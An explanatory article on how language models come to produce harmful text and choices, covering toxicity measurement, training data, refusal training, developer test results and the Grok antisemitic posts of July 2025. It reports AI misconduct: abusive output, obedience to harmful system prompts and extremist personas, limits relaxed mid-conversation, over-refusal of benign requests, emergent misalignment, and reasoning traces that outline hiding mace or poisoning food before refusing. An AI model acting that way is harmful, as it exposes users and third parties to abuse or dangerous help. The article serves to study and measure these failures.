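# Harmful Output from Language Models and Restricting Models to a Fixed Set of Outputs

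## What harmful output is and how a language model produces text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Chatbots and writing assistants run on language models, as do many systems that sort, rank or label documents. Language models sometimes produce harmful output, which is text that insults, threatens or demeans people, or gives dangerous help or damaging advice. Developers try to prevent it by training the models further, filtering the text they produce, or restricting them to a list of outputs fixed in advance. These methods give very different guarantees, for reasons that depend on how a model produces text.

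### From prompt to reply

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, give the example of "This is preposterous!", which might be split into six tokens, with three ("prepo", "ster", "ous") for "preposterous". A model's vocabulary, the list of all the tokens it can use, generally has between 30,000 and 250,000 entries.

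The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including the user's question, any earlier conversation, and often instructions from the developer that the user never sees. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

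Suppose the prompt is "My new neighbours are" and, to keep the arithmetic small, only four tokens have any real chance of coming next. (The numbers are invented.)

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| very | 0.50 |
| kind | 0.30 |
| noisy | 0.19 |
| scum | 0.01 |

Say the software picks "very". The model now computes fresh probabilities for whatever follows "My new neighbours are very": perhaps 0.60 for "kind", and after that 0.90 for a full stop that ends the reply. The probability of the whole reply "very kind." is the product, 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.27. For a reply made of the tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$, the general rule is

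$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

By the same rule, if a full stop follows "scum" with probability 0.80, the reply "scum." has probability 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008, or eight replies in a thousand. If a hundred people send this prompt, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them gets the insult (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰).

The output depends heavily on how the software picks each token, and Chang and Bergen list four common rules for this. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable token, so the reply here would always begin with "very". Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/τ, for a chosen number τ, rescales the results to sum to 1, and then draws a token at random. At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. At τ = 2 the chance of "scum" rises from 1% to 5.6%, and at τ = 0.5 it drops to about 0.03%. Top-k sampling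 draws only from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.9. With k = 3, or with a total of 0.9, "scum" can't be picked.

These rules are not a safety measure, because they remove improbable tokens, which are not necessarily the harmful ones. After a prompt that quotes a furious quarrel, an insult may well be the most likely token, and then greedy sampling will always pick it. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used nucleus sampling with a total probability of 0.9 and still drew abusive text from all five models they tested.

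In open generation, a model can write any sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty tokens, too many for anyone to read in advance. Mitigations act on this set in different ways. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or judgements, changes the probabilities. It might reduce the probability of "scum" from one in a hundred to one in a million, but the model could still write it. An output filter doesn't change the probabilities, but removes whatever a classifier flags after the model has written it. A candidate set is a list of outputs fixed before the model answers, and the model can return only outputs on that list.

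### Harmful output and harmful choices

If every entry in a candidate set is civil, the model cannot insult anyone in its own words. It can still pick the wrong entry, which is a different kind of harm.

The harm in harmful output lies in the text itself. Abuse is the clearest example. Dangerous help is harder to identify, because alarming words don't determine whether a reply is harmful. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply to a harmful request as harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, addresses the request, and would actually help. By that test, telling a would-be bomb-maker to fill a bottle with water is not harmful, and neither is replying "Happy to help" with nothing after it. A reply that contains a working recipe is still harmful if it includes a page of warnings, since the reader can skip them.

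A language model can give harmful advice in response to an innocent question. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rated real health conversations with OpenAI's chatbot in four countries on a scale from 1 (riskiest) to 7, and gave each conversation the score of its worst message. The median was 6 in all four countries, so most of the advice was fine. Unsafe replies were most likely when users asked about their own symptoms, test results, medicines or ongoing conditions, and people are likely to act on the answers to such questions.

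A harmful choice is a selection, such as a label, a ranking or an action, that injures or wrongs someone even though its wording is inoffensive. For example, a hospital might have a model answer "invite" or "reject" to each job application. If the model rejects a qualified nurse because of her surname, she loses an interview, though the word "reject" isn't abusive. Models readily make such judgments. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-Mini, a small OpenAI model, about hiring, credit scores and visa extensions. It often answered in a single sentence with no disclaimer, for instance predicting a credit score of 700 to 750.

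### How researchers measure harm

One way to judge whether output is harmful is to ask people. *SimBench* (2025) describes the DICES dataset, in which 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations where users had tried to provoke a chatbot. The raters said whether the last response seemed unsafe for any reason, answering yes, no or unsure.

People often disagree about whether a comment is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) collected five ratings per comment and found some disagreement on 85% of comments. All five raters agreed on only 28% of the comments whose median rating was "not at all toxic". When all five found a comment toxic, they rarely agreed on the type of toxicity, such as a threat or an insult. Carelessness surely explains some of this disagreement, but raters' own experience of harassment also affected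 their ratings, and *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found that specialised pools of raters scored some comments quite differently from a control pool.

Human rating is also slow, so much of the research relies on a toxicity score: an automatic classifier's estimate of the probability that readers would find a text rude or abusive. The usual source has been Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. (The service is about to disappear. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day.)

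A classifier of this sort learns from rated comments. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* the training target is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic, so a score of 0.8 can be read as a prediction that about eight in ten readers would object. A higher score does not mean that the text is worse, because mild rudeness that everybody notices can score higher than a vicious remark that only its targets understand.

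Researchers disagree about whether the score can be read as a probability. Gehman and colleagues read it that way because Jigsaw had calibrated it, and they called a text toxic if it scored above 0.5. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Toxic comments are much rarer in real collections. They made up 9.6% of the test set of Wikipedia discussion comments that Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) used in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. In the balanced collection, a score of 0.8 means the odds that a comment is toxic are four to one. If only the share of toxic comments changes to match the Wikipedia test set, the odds become 4 × 0.096/0.904, or a probability of about 30%. So the score may well be a probability,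 but only for a collection in which about half the comments are toxic.

The classifier learned from comments written by people, and it does less well on text written by machines. When Gehman and colleagues checked its ratings by hand, they agreed with it on 88% of human-written samples but only 80% of samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* collection with a later version, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49%, although the text had not changed.

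The best-known error is giving a high toxicity score to text that merely mentions a minority group. Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw found that early classifiers scored "I am a gay man" unreasonably high, and traced this to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. Since about a tenth of all comments were toxic, these figures imply that more than half of the comments using the word were toxic, so a classifier could do rather well in training by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the identity terms, reduced the bias with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments.

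*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) found that the bias was smaller in a later Perspective model but still present. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports a score of 32% for a polite sentence beginning "As a Black woman" and 3% for the same sentence beginning "As a French man". Scores can also be too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. They also note that the classifier systematically misses hatred that relies on background knowledge instead of rude words.

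Toxicity scores are unsuitable for two of the three kinds of harmful output. Instructions for making a poison, for example, can be perfectly polite. For harms like that, researchers now mostly use model judges, in which a second language model receives the request, the reply and a set of criteria, and judges the reply. This works much better than searching for telltale phrases. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a phrase detector marked under 1% of replies as unsafe and missed most of the bad ones. The model judge agreed closely with a human annotator on 185 replies, with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), humans and model judges rated 80 examples. On the models' written reasoning, the judges matched human ratings 84.7% of the time, while humans matched one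 another 80.9% of the time.

On many tasks a model judge is about as good as a person, but it makes some odd mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested a widely used judging prompt that tells the judge to treat replies such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" as harmless when no guide follows. The judge still gave these empty replies an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1.

Agreement also depends heavily on the kind of harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six models judge whether the same replies were safe. On violence and other overt harms in English, the judges' agreement was 0.60 on a scale that works like kappa. On regulated advice and automated decisions it was −0.04, no better than chance, even though their verdicts matched 74% of the time. Verdicts can match that often by chance when most of them are the same. For example, two judges who each say "safe" at random nine times in ten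 will match 82% of the time. Part of the disagreement arose because one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most of these replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. This category covers questions about credit, hiring and visas, where a harmful choice is most likely and the wording gives a judge the least evidence.

Newer classifiers show a different kind of identity bias from older ones. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four language models 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven different groups, and asked whether the result was hate speech. All four models scored above 0.95 on overall accuracy. The older bias, flagging harmless mentions of some groups more than others, largely disappeared when the sentences were identical except for the group named. But two of the models missed hateful statements about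 women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In 22 of the 30 templates that the worse model missed, its explanation attributed the statement about women to personal dislike or a quarrel with one individual, but identified an attack on a group when the target was, for example, trans people. Telling the models that sex is a protected characteristic did not close the gap. Each model was choosing between two permitted labels, and although the label "not hateful" is inoffensive in itself, returning it for a hateful statement is harmful if a website relies on that label to decide what stays up.

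## Why some prompts lead models to harmful text

Language models learn abusive language from their training text. Whether a model produces it in a particular reply depends largely on the prompt's style, what the user requests, and any character or tone the user asks the model to adopt. Developers also train most current models to refuse harmful requests. This usually works, but it competes with the training that makes models helpful.

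### Abusive text in the training data

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. For each token, the training software computes a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss.

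Suppose that 1% of the passages resembling "My new neighbours are" continue with an insult, and that the model gives insults a total probability of *q*. Its average loss on that choice is

$$-0.01 \log q - 0.99 \log (1-q)$$

which is smallest when *q* = 0.01. A model that gave insults no chance at all would have an infinite loss, since some of the passages do contain them. So the best predictor expects insults exactly as often as people write them, and nothing in the loss depends on whether the text hurts anyone.

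Language models can learn abuse from their training text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web documents that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. Gehman and colleagues ran these documents through the toxicity classifier and found that 4.3% of them, or roughly 340,000, scored 0.5 or more. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of this collection, 2.1% did. OpenAI's collection had twice the share even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums. Both percentages are rough, because the classifier disagreed with the researchers on 12% of human-written texts, which is more than either share. It also gives slightly higher scores to texts that are more likely to be in African American English.

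At least 63,000 documents in GPT-2's training data had also appeared in forums that Reddit banned or quarantined (put behind a barrier), including 4,000 from a forum called WhiteRights. At least 272,000 came from news sites that raters judged to have low or mixed reliability. In OpenWebText, less reliable news sites tended to have a larger share of toxic articles. The true numbers are probably much higher, because the researchers could trace only the roughly 2.3 million documents that appeared in both OpenWebText and GPT-2's training data.

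None of this proves that the abusive documents caused the abusive output, but one experiment comes close. Gehman and colleagues continued pretraining GPT-2 on about 150,000 of the most toxic documents in OpenWebText, then prompted the model with only a start-of-text marker. The original GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing toxic text at least once in 25 tries. After the extra training, the chance was 93%. After the same amount of training on the least toxic documents, it was 9%. Since the starting model and the procedure were the same, the difference must come from the documents.

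Ordinary training data was enough to make models write toxic text. All the models in the study did so within 100 unprompted tries, and most produced a text with a toxicity score above 0.9 within 1,000.

### Continuing in the style of the prompt

A prompt changes which parts of the training data the model's next words are likely to resemble. The most likely continuation of half a recipe is the rest of the recipe, while the most likely continuation of half a quarrel may be an insult, even though insults are rare in the training data as a whole.

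*RealToxicityPrompts* was the first large test of how prompts taken from human-written text lead models to harmful text. Gehman and colleagues scored sentences from OpenWebText for toxicity and sampled 100,000 of them, 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens on average, as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic on their own, and about 77,000 were not. Each model continued each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time.

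The study counts five models, but two of them are CTRL in different settings. CTRL takes a code at the start of the prompt that selects a kind of text, and the researchers ran it with a code for web text and with a code for Wikipedia. The other three are GPT-1, which was trained on about 7,000 books, GPT-2, which was trained on web pages, and GPT-3, which was trained on a much larger mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia. All of them had only pretraining, without the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse, so the results are of historical interest now but still show what pretraining does by itself.

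| Model | Non-toxic prompts with toxic text at least once in 25 tries | Toxic prompts with toxic text at least once in 25 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web code | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 44% | 82% |

Model size made almost no difference. GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many weights as the version of GPT-2 in the table, but its rates are within two percentage points of GPT-2's.

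The figure of 50% is easy to misread, because it describes 25 tries and not one. If every non-toxic prompt had the same chance *p* of producing toxic text on each try, then for GPT-3

$$1-(1-p)^{25} = 0.5, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.5^{1/25} \approx 0.027$$

or about 2.7% per try. The same calculation for toxic prompts gives 7.8%.

Prompts differ, however, and this raises the average chance of toxic text per try. Suppose that half the prompts produce toxic text on 0.5% of tries and the other half on 8.2%. The first half will produce it at least once in 25 tries about 12% of the time, and the second half about 88% of the time, for an overall figure of 50%. The average chance per try is then 4.3%. It is higher because a prompt counts only once, however many of its 25 continuations are toxic. In the most extreme case, half the prompts always produce toxic text and the rest never do, so the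 average is 50% per try. The published figure is therefore compatible with any average from 2.7% to 50%, though I doubt the true average is anywhere near the top of that range.

The non-toxic prompts were also far from a random sample of harmless text. Half of the original sentences were toxic as a whole, but only about a fifth of the prompts were, so at least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must be the harmless first halves of toxic sentences. Prompts taken from ordinary web sentences would presumably have led to toxic text less often.

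Recitation of the second halves from memory can't be the main explanation for the harmful text, because GPT-1 had seen only books and yet had the highest rates in the table. CTRL and GPT-2 may sometimes have recited them, since OpenWebText was part of CTRL's training data and overlapped with GPT-2's.

For 1,225 of the prompts, or about 1.2%, each of the five models wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". Gehman and colleagues don't explain why, but one would expect this from a program that imitates text. An opening quotation mark introduces someone's speech, and people say things in quotations that a newspaper would not say in its own voice. "Full of" is the first half of a common vulgar phrase. A filter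 that checked prompts only for offensive words would miss both kinds of prompt.

Models also tend to copy from their prompts. GPT-2 was more likely to swear if the prompt contained swearing, and more likely to mention a minority group if the prompt mentioned one. Both effects were statistically clear but small. The correlation for swearing was 0.17, so swearing in the prompt explained only about 3% of the variation in swearing in the output.

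### Instructions that set a persona or tone

An instruction is part of the prompt, so it changes the probabilities of the next tokens like the rest of the prompt does. CTRL's codes are an early and very simple example. When the prompt was only the Wikipedia code, which instructs the model to write like an encyclopedia, CTRL's output was much less toxic than that of the other models. Most of this advantage disappeared when the code was followed by half a sentence of web text, about a dozen tokens. The toxicity rate on non-toxic prompts was then 44% instead of 50%.

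Current models follow instructions far more reliably than earlier ones because developers train them to. A developer normally puts instructions in a system prompt, a text that precedes the user's first message. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic sent the model clearly harmful requests, first without a system prompt and then with the claude.ai website's system prompt, which includes safety instructions. With the same weights, adding the system prompt cut the share of harmful replies to less than a tenth of what it had been.

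The same sensitivity to instructions is a weakness when the instructions are bad. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, although it did better on most measures of alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). Fable 5.1 more often follows system prompts that tell it to assert something false, at least when the falsehood seems mostly harmless.

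Personas are a special case because imitating an unpleasant character accurately means writing unpleasant text. If a prompt asks for the words of a violent extremist, the most probable continuation is extremist rhetoric, and a model that follows the instruction well will write it. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 was slightly more likely than the previous model to adopt an extremist persona for a supposedly academic or historical exercise. They had seen a similar weakness in Claude Opus 5 with fiction and role-play prompts.

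When a model plays a character, whether its output is harmful depends on what the character says. A villain's threat in a novel is harmless, but a working recipe for a poison is just as dangerous in a villain's dialogue as anywhere else. Forbidding unpleasant characters would block a lot of harmless fiction and still allow polite characters to give dangerous help.

### Training to be helpful and training to refuse

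After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model that continues text so that it answers requests. The examples and judgements they use favour useful, complete answers, but also favour refusing harmful requests. These two aims don't conflict for most requests, but they can when part of a useful answer is harmful, or when the same question could come from a nurse or from someone planning to poison a person.

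Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful replies somewhat more often than Claude Opus 5, and requests about illegal drugs accounted for most of the difference. In one test, the model declined to name a dose for injection but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic counted such replies as failures because of the procedural detail, but noted that its grading was deliberately conservative and that many of the replies discouraged drug use. One can reasonably disagree with the grade, because advice on safer injection might prevent an infection in someone who is going to inject anyway, but it might also help someone to inject who would otherwise have been put off.

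Long conversations make the conflict harder to manage. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing why the user wanted the information, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. In tests on covert influence campaigns, it wrote legitimate campaign messages but declined to produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people. That limit is sensible, but a model has to work out where to stop in every conversation.

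A refusal also doesn't show whether the model could have written the harmful reply. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this by looking for the weights that harmful replies depend on, setting them to zero, and testing what the model could still do.

They began with harmful replies from versions of each model that no longer refused. For each reply they computed the loss *L* = −log *P*(reply | prompt), and gave every weight *W* an importance score:

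$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −*W*, so the loss changes by approximately −*I*(*W*). Suppose a weight is 0.02 and its derivative is −3. Its score, *I*(*W*), is −0.06, so removing the weight would increase the loss by about 0.06 and multiply the probability of the harmful reply by e^−0.06, or about 0.94. A strongly negative score means the weight helps produce the harmful reply.

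Orgad and colleagues averaged each weight's scores over many harmful replies and selected the weights with the most negative averages. They then scored the weights on ordinary instructions and answers, and kept any that mattered a lot for those. They set the rest of the selected weights to zero. These made up about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the model, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

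The score is only an approximation and treats each weight separately, so the real evidence is the effect of removing the weights. Removing them sharply reduced the harmfulness of replies in the three main models, one from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Harmfulness fell even when the researchers had also prevented the model from refusing, in which case the model often wrote incoherent text. The models' scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge stayed much the same. Removing an equally sized random set of weights, or the next weights in the ranking, did not have the same effect.

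The method made the models worse at following instructions, partly because they refused too often, and they turned down more harmless questions about personal finance. When Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, they could not separate it from the model's other abilities.

The effect carried over from one kind of harm to another. The researchers chose weights using only requests for malicious software, excluding any that also belonged to the category they meant to test. Removing those weights substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm, and sexual content. Almost every other pairing of categories gave a similar result. This is surprising because a computer virus and a racist insult have very little in common as text, although developers train models to refuse both.

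Alignment training, the fine-tuning that includes training to refuse, seems to be why the weights behind harmful output can be separated from those behind general ability. Orgad and colleagues removed increasing numbers of weights from models before and after this training and recorded how much harmfulness and general ability each model lost. After the training, they could reduce harmfulness a lot with little loss of general ability, whereas before it the two generally fell together. The researchers also followed one model, OLMo 3, through successive stages of its training. At early stages, the apparent separation depended on the model's refusals and vanished when the researchers disabled them. The separation survived this test only from the stage at which the developers trained the model to prefer the better of two replies.

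These comparisons are suggestive, but later versions of a model have also had more training in general, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could fully separate the two explanations. To support their own explanation, they point to an instruction-following model from the French company Mistral that lacked explicit alignment training and showed no such separation once refusals were no longer a factor.

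They also note that removing the weights shows that the weights are necessary for much of the model's harmful output, but not that they are sufficient. A model with only those weights could not write a threat, or any other text, because it would lack grammar, vocabulary and everything else needed to write a sentence. So the result does not show that the model contains a small "harm module" that works by itself.

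After the removal, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their ability to comply, although some of the restored replies had the form of a harmful answer without usable content. Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate that alignment training puts in front of the ability to write harmful text. The training also seems to concentrate that ability in fewer weights, but it doesn't remove it, so a prompt that fails to trigger a refusal can still lead to a harmful reply.

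Further training can also make a model respond harmfully to harmless prompts. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Orgad and colleagues found a small set of weights behind this too. Removing them before the fine-tuning reduced harmful answers on other subjects, though the model still learned to give the bad advice. Removing the weights for harmful replies did not help, so emergent misalignment appears to be a different problem, and training a model to refuse harmful requests may do little to prevent it.

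### Harmful replies from leading models in late 2026

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 give the clearest overall failure rates for a recent leading model. They cover 16 subjects in seven languages, with one set of plainly harmful requests and another of benign requests on sensitive subjects. The model fails if it helps with a harmful request or refuses a benign one. The table gives both failure rates, with and without the claude.ai system prompt. Fable 5.1 dates from September 2026, and Anthropic released its successor in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

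| Model | Harmful replies, no system prompt | Harmful replies, claude.ai | Benign requests refused, no system prompt | Benign requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For each model, the system prompt reduced harmful replies and increased refusals of benign requests, as one would expect if the two kinds of training compete. The tradeoff was very good for Fable 5.1, which gave almost five percentage points fewer harmful replies and only a third of a point more unnecessary refusals. But without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave fewer harmful replies than Sonnet 5 and also refused fewer benign requests, so better training can reduce both kinds of failure at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System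 Card* (2026) likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones.

These rates and GPT-3's 50% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that models have become ten or a hundred times safer. Gehman and colleagues counted abusive language in 25 continuations of half a sentence, while Anthropic counts help with harmful requests. The measures differ even more for ordinary requests, because the benign test records only whether the model refused. A reply that gave dangerous advice in response to an innocent question about a medicine would pass.

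Testing single messages also misses many of the failures that occur in conversations. In child safety tests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.9% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations, in which another model played a user with harmful aims. Some of this drop is expected, because a long conversation gives the model more chances to fail and is graded differently. With the claude.ai system prompt, it behaved appropriately throughout 100% of the longer conversations.

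OpenAI's main tests use real conversations that its earlier models handled badly. This makes the tests good for comparing models, and GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of them. But OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Requests written to defeat refusals are even harder for models to handle. On a set of these requests about cyberattacks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

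Both companies ran their main tests without the outer safeguards used when a model is deployed, such as separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. The rates are therefore closer to what a model writes than to what people see. They can also change quickly between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent test of OpenAI's next flagship model, using requests related to biological misuse. With the outer classifiers off, an early version rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused all along, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed that the model itself rarely refused.

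## When harmful output reaches a person

Developers' failure rates count what a model writes. How much harm the text does depends on where it goes next.

### Five routes for the same sentence

Suppose a large landlord uses a language model to handle repair requests. A tenant reports a broken boiler, and the model writes, "This tenant is a liar and a parasite."

If a chatbot shows the sentence at once, the tenant reads the insult before anyone can step in. If the chatbot posts it on the landlord's public page, her neighbours read it too, and some may believe it. Bad advice can also hurt people who have never used the chatbot. A reply that tells the tenant to relight the boiler despite a smell of gas endangers the family next door as well.

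If the model writes drafts for an employee, he presumably deletes the insult, but having read it may make him slower to believe the tenant. Reviewers also catch rude text more easily than wrong text. An employee will notice the word "parasite", but a confident, incorrect sentence about relighting boilers looks like any other, and he may send it if he has sixty drafts to approve before lunch.

The output may instead go to another program. Suppose software uses the model's assessments of tenants to order the repair queue, and it puts this tenant last because the model called them a liar. The tenant spends three weeks without heating, even though nobody reads the sentence. A harmful choice from a fixed set of outputs, such as the label "routine", a credibility score of 2 out of 10 or a command that closes the case, can have the same result, and the tenant may never learn that a model made the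 choice.

Many current models work through a request in a reasoning trace before answering it. The insult might appear in the trace, followed by a polite reply. The tenant sees only the reply unless the product shows traces. The insult stays in the stored logs, where engineers, auditors and anyone who steals a copy can read it. The insult may also have made the reply less helpful.

Finally, a filter may block the sentence. The tenant then doesn't see the insult, but her boiler is still broken and she may get no reply at all. An employee who checks what the filter has blocked will read the insult instead.

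### Counting exposures

An exposure occurs when a person sees a harmful output. The expected number is

$$\text{expected exposures} = \text{outputs} \times \text{harmful rate} \times \text{share passing the checks} \times \text{share seen}$$

Each factor applies only to what remains after the previous one. For instance, the share that passes the checks is the share of harmful outputs that pass. A filter that passes 99% of all outputs might still stop most of the harmful ones.

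Say the landlord gets 100,000 requests a year, and the model writes something abusive for one in a thousand of them when it can write freely. An output filter catches 80% of the abuse. The landlord could use this model as a public chatbot, as a drafting aid for staff who open 90% of the drafts, or as a classifier that can return only "urgent" or "routine". (All these numbers are invented.)

| Use | Outputs | Abusive rate | Share passing the checks | Share seen | Expected exposures |
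|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 100,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 100% | 20 |
| Drafting aid | 100,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 90% | 18 |
| Label-only classifier | 100,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The drafting aid causes almost as many exposures as the chatbot, but to staff instead of tenants. If staff carelessly send one in twenty of the 18 abusive drafts they open each year, about one tenant a year receives an insult (18 × 0.05 = 0.9).

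Neither label is abusive, so the classifier causes no exposures to abusive text, but it can still make harmful choices. If 2,000 of the requests are urgent and it labels 3% of those "routine", 60 households with gas leaks or no heating will wait too long. That is three times the number of people the chatbot insults, and the harm to each is probably worse. (If the model writes a reasoning trace before choosing a label, the trace can be abusive too, and then anyone who reads the logs is exposed.)

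The formula also gives every exposure equal weight, although one workable recipe for a poison matters more than 20 insults. The person who sees the recipe may welcome it, since the victims will be other people. For public posts, the last factor has to be the average number of people who see each post. If the chatbot's 20 abusive replies were posted on a public page and 500 people read each one, there would be 10,000 exposures.

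### Direct publication: Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It has an account on X, Musk's social network, where it replies to users in public. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

xAI blamed an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update* quotes the company's explanation that the update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. One of them told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist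 content* reports. xAI also said that the update made Grok draw on existing posts by X users, even extremist ones. Both changes worked through the prompt. The instructions set a tone, and the extremist posts gave the model something to continue.

The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI paused Grok's public replies, although users could still talk to it privately. By early evening the Grok account had announced that xAI was deleting the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). xAI later removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

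Pausing the replies immediately kept new output from reaching the public and required no change to the model. Deleting the old posts prevented further exposure to them, but people had already seen them, and by then news organisations were reporting on them. Any checks xAI had in place before then had failed to stop the posts.

The apology described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", which is hard to accept in full. The update probably did trigger the posts, but the instruction quoted above was to be blunt and didn't mention Hitler, so the rest of their content must have come from the model's training and the posts it was reading. Musk himself blamed the model on 12 July, writing in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system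 prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Three days earlier he had called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". These explanations can all be true, since a bad prompt does the most harm when the model has learned from a lot of extremist text and follows instructions readily.

An earlier change may also have contributed. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI blamed the 7 July update, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the earlier one mattered.

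### Harmful text in reasoning traces

A model can refuse a request after writing out much of what the user wanted. In an example from *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model describes ways to conceal the spray in its reasoning trace, then refuses in its final answer. In a case from *Chain of Risk*, a user asks how to put poison in someone's food. The model considers the dose, how to disguise the taste and how to avoid detection in its trace, then declines and suggests a crisis hotline.

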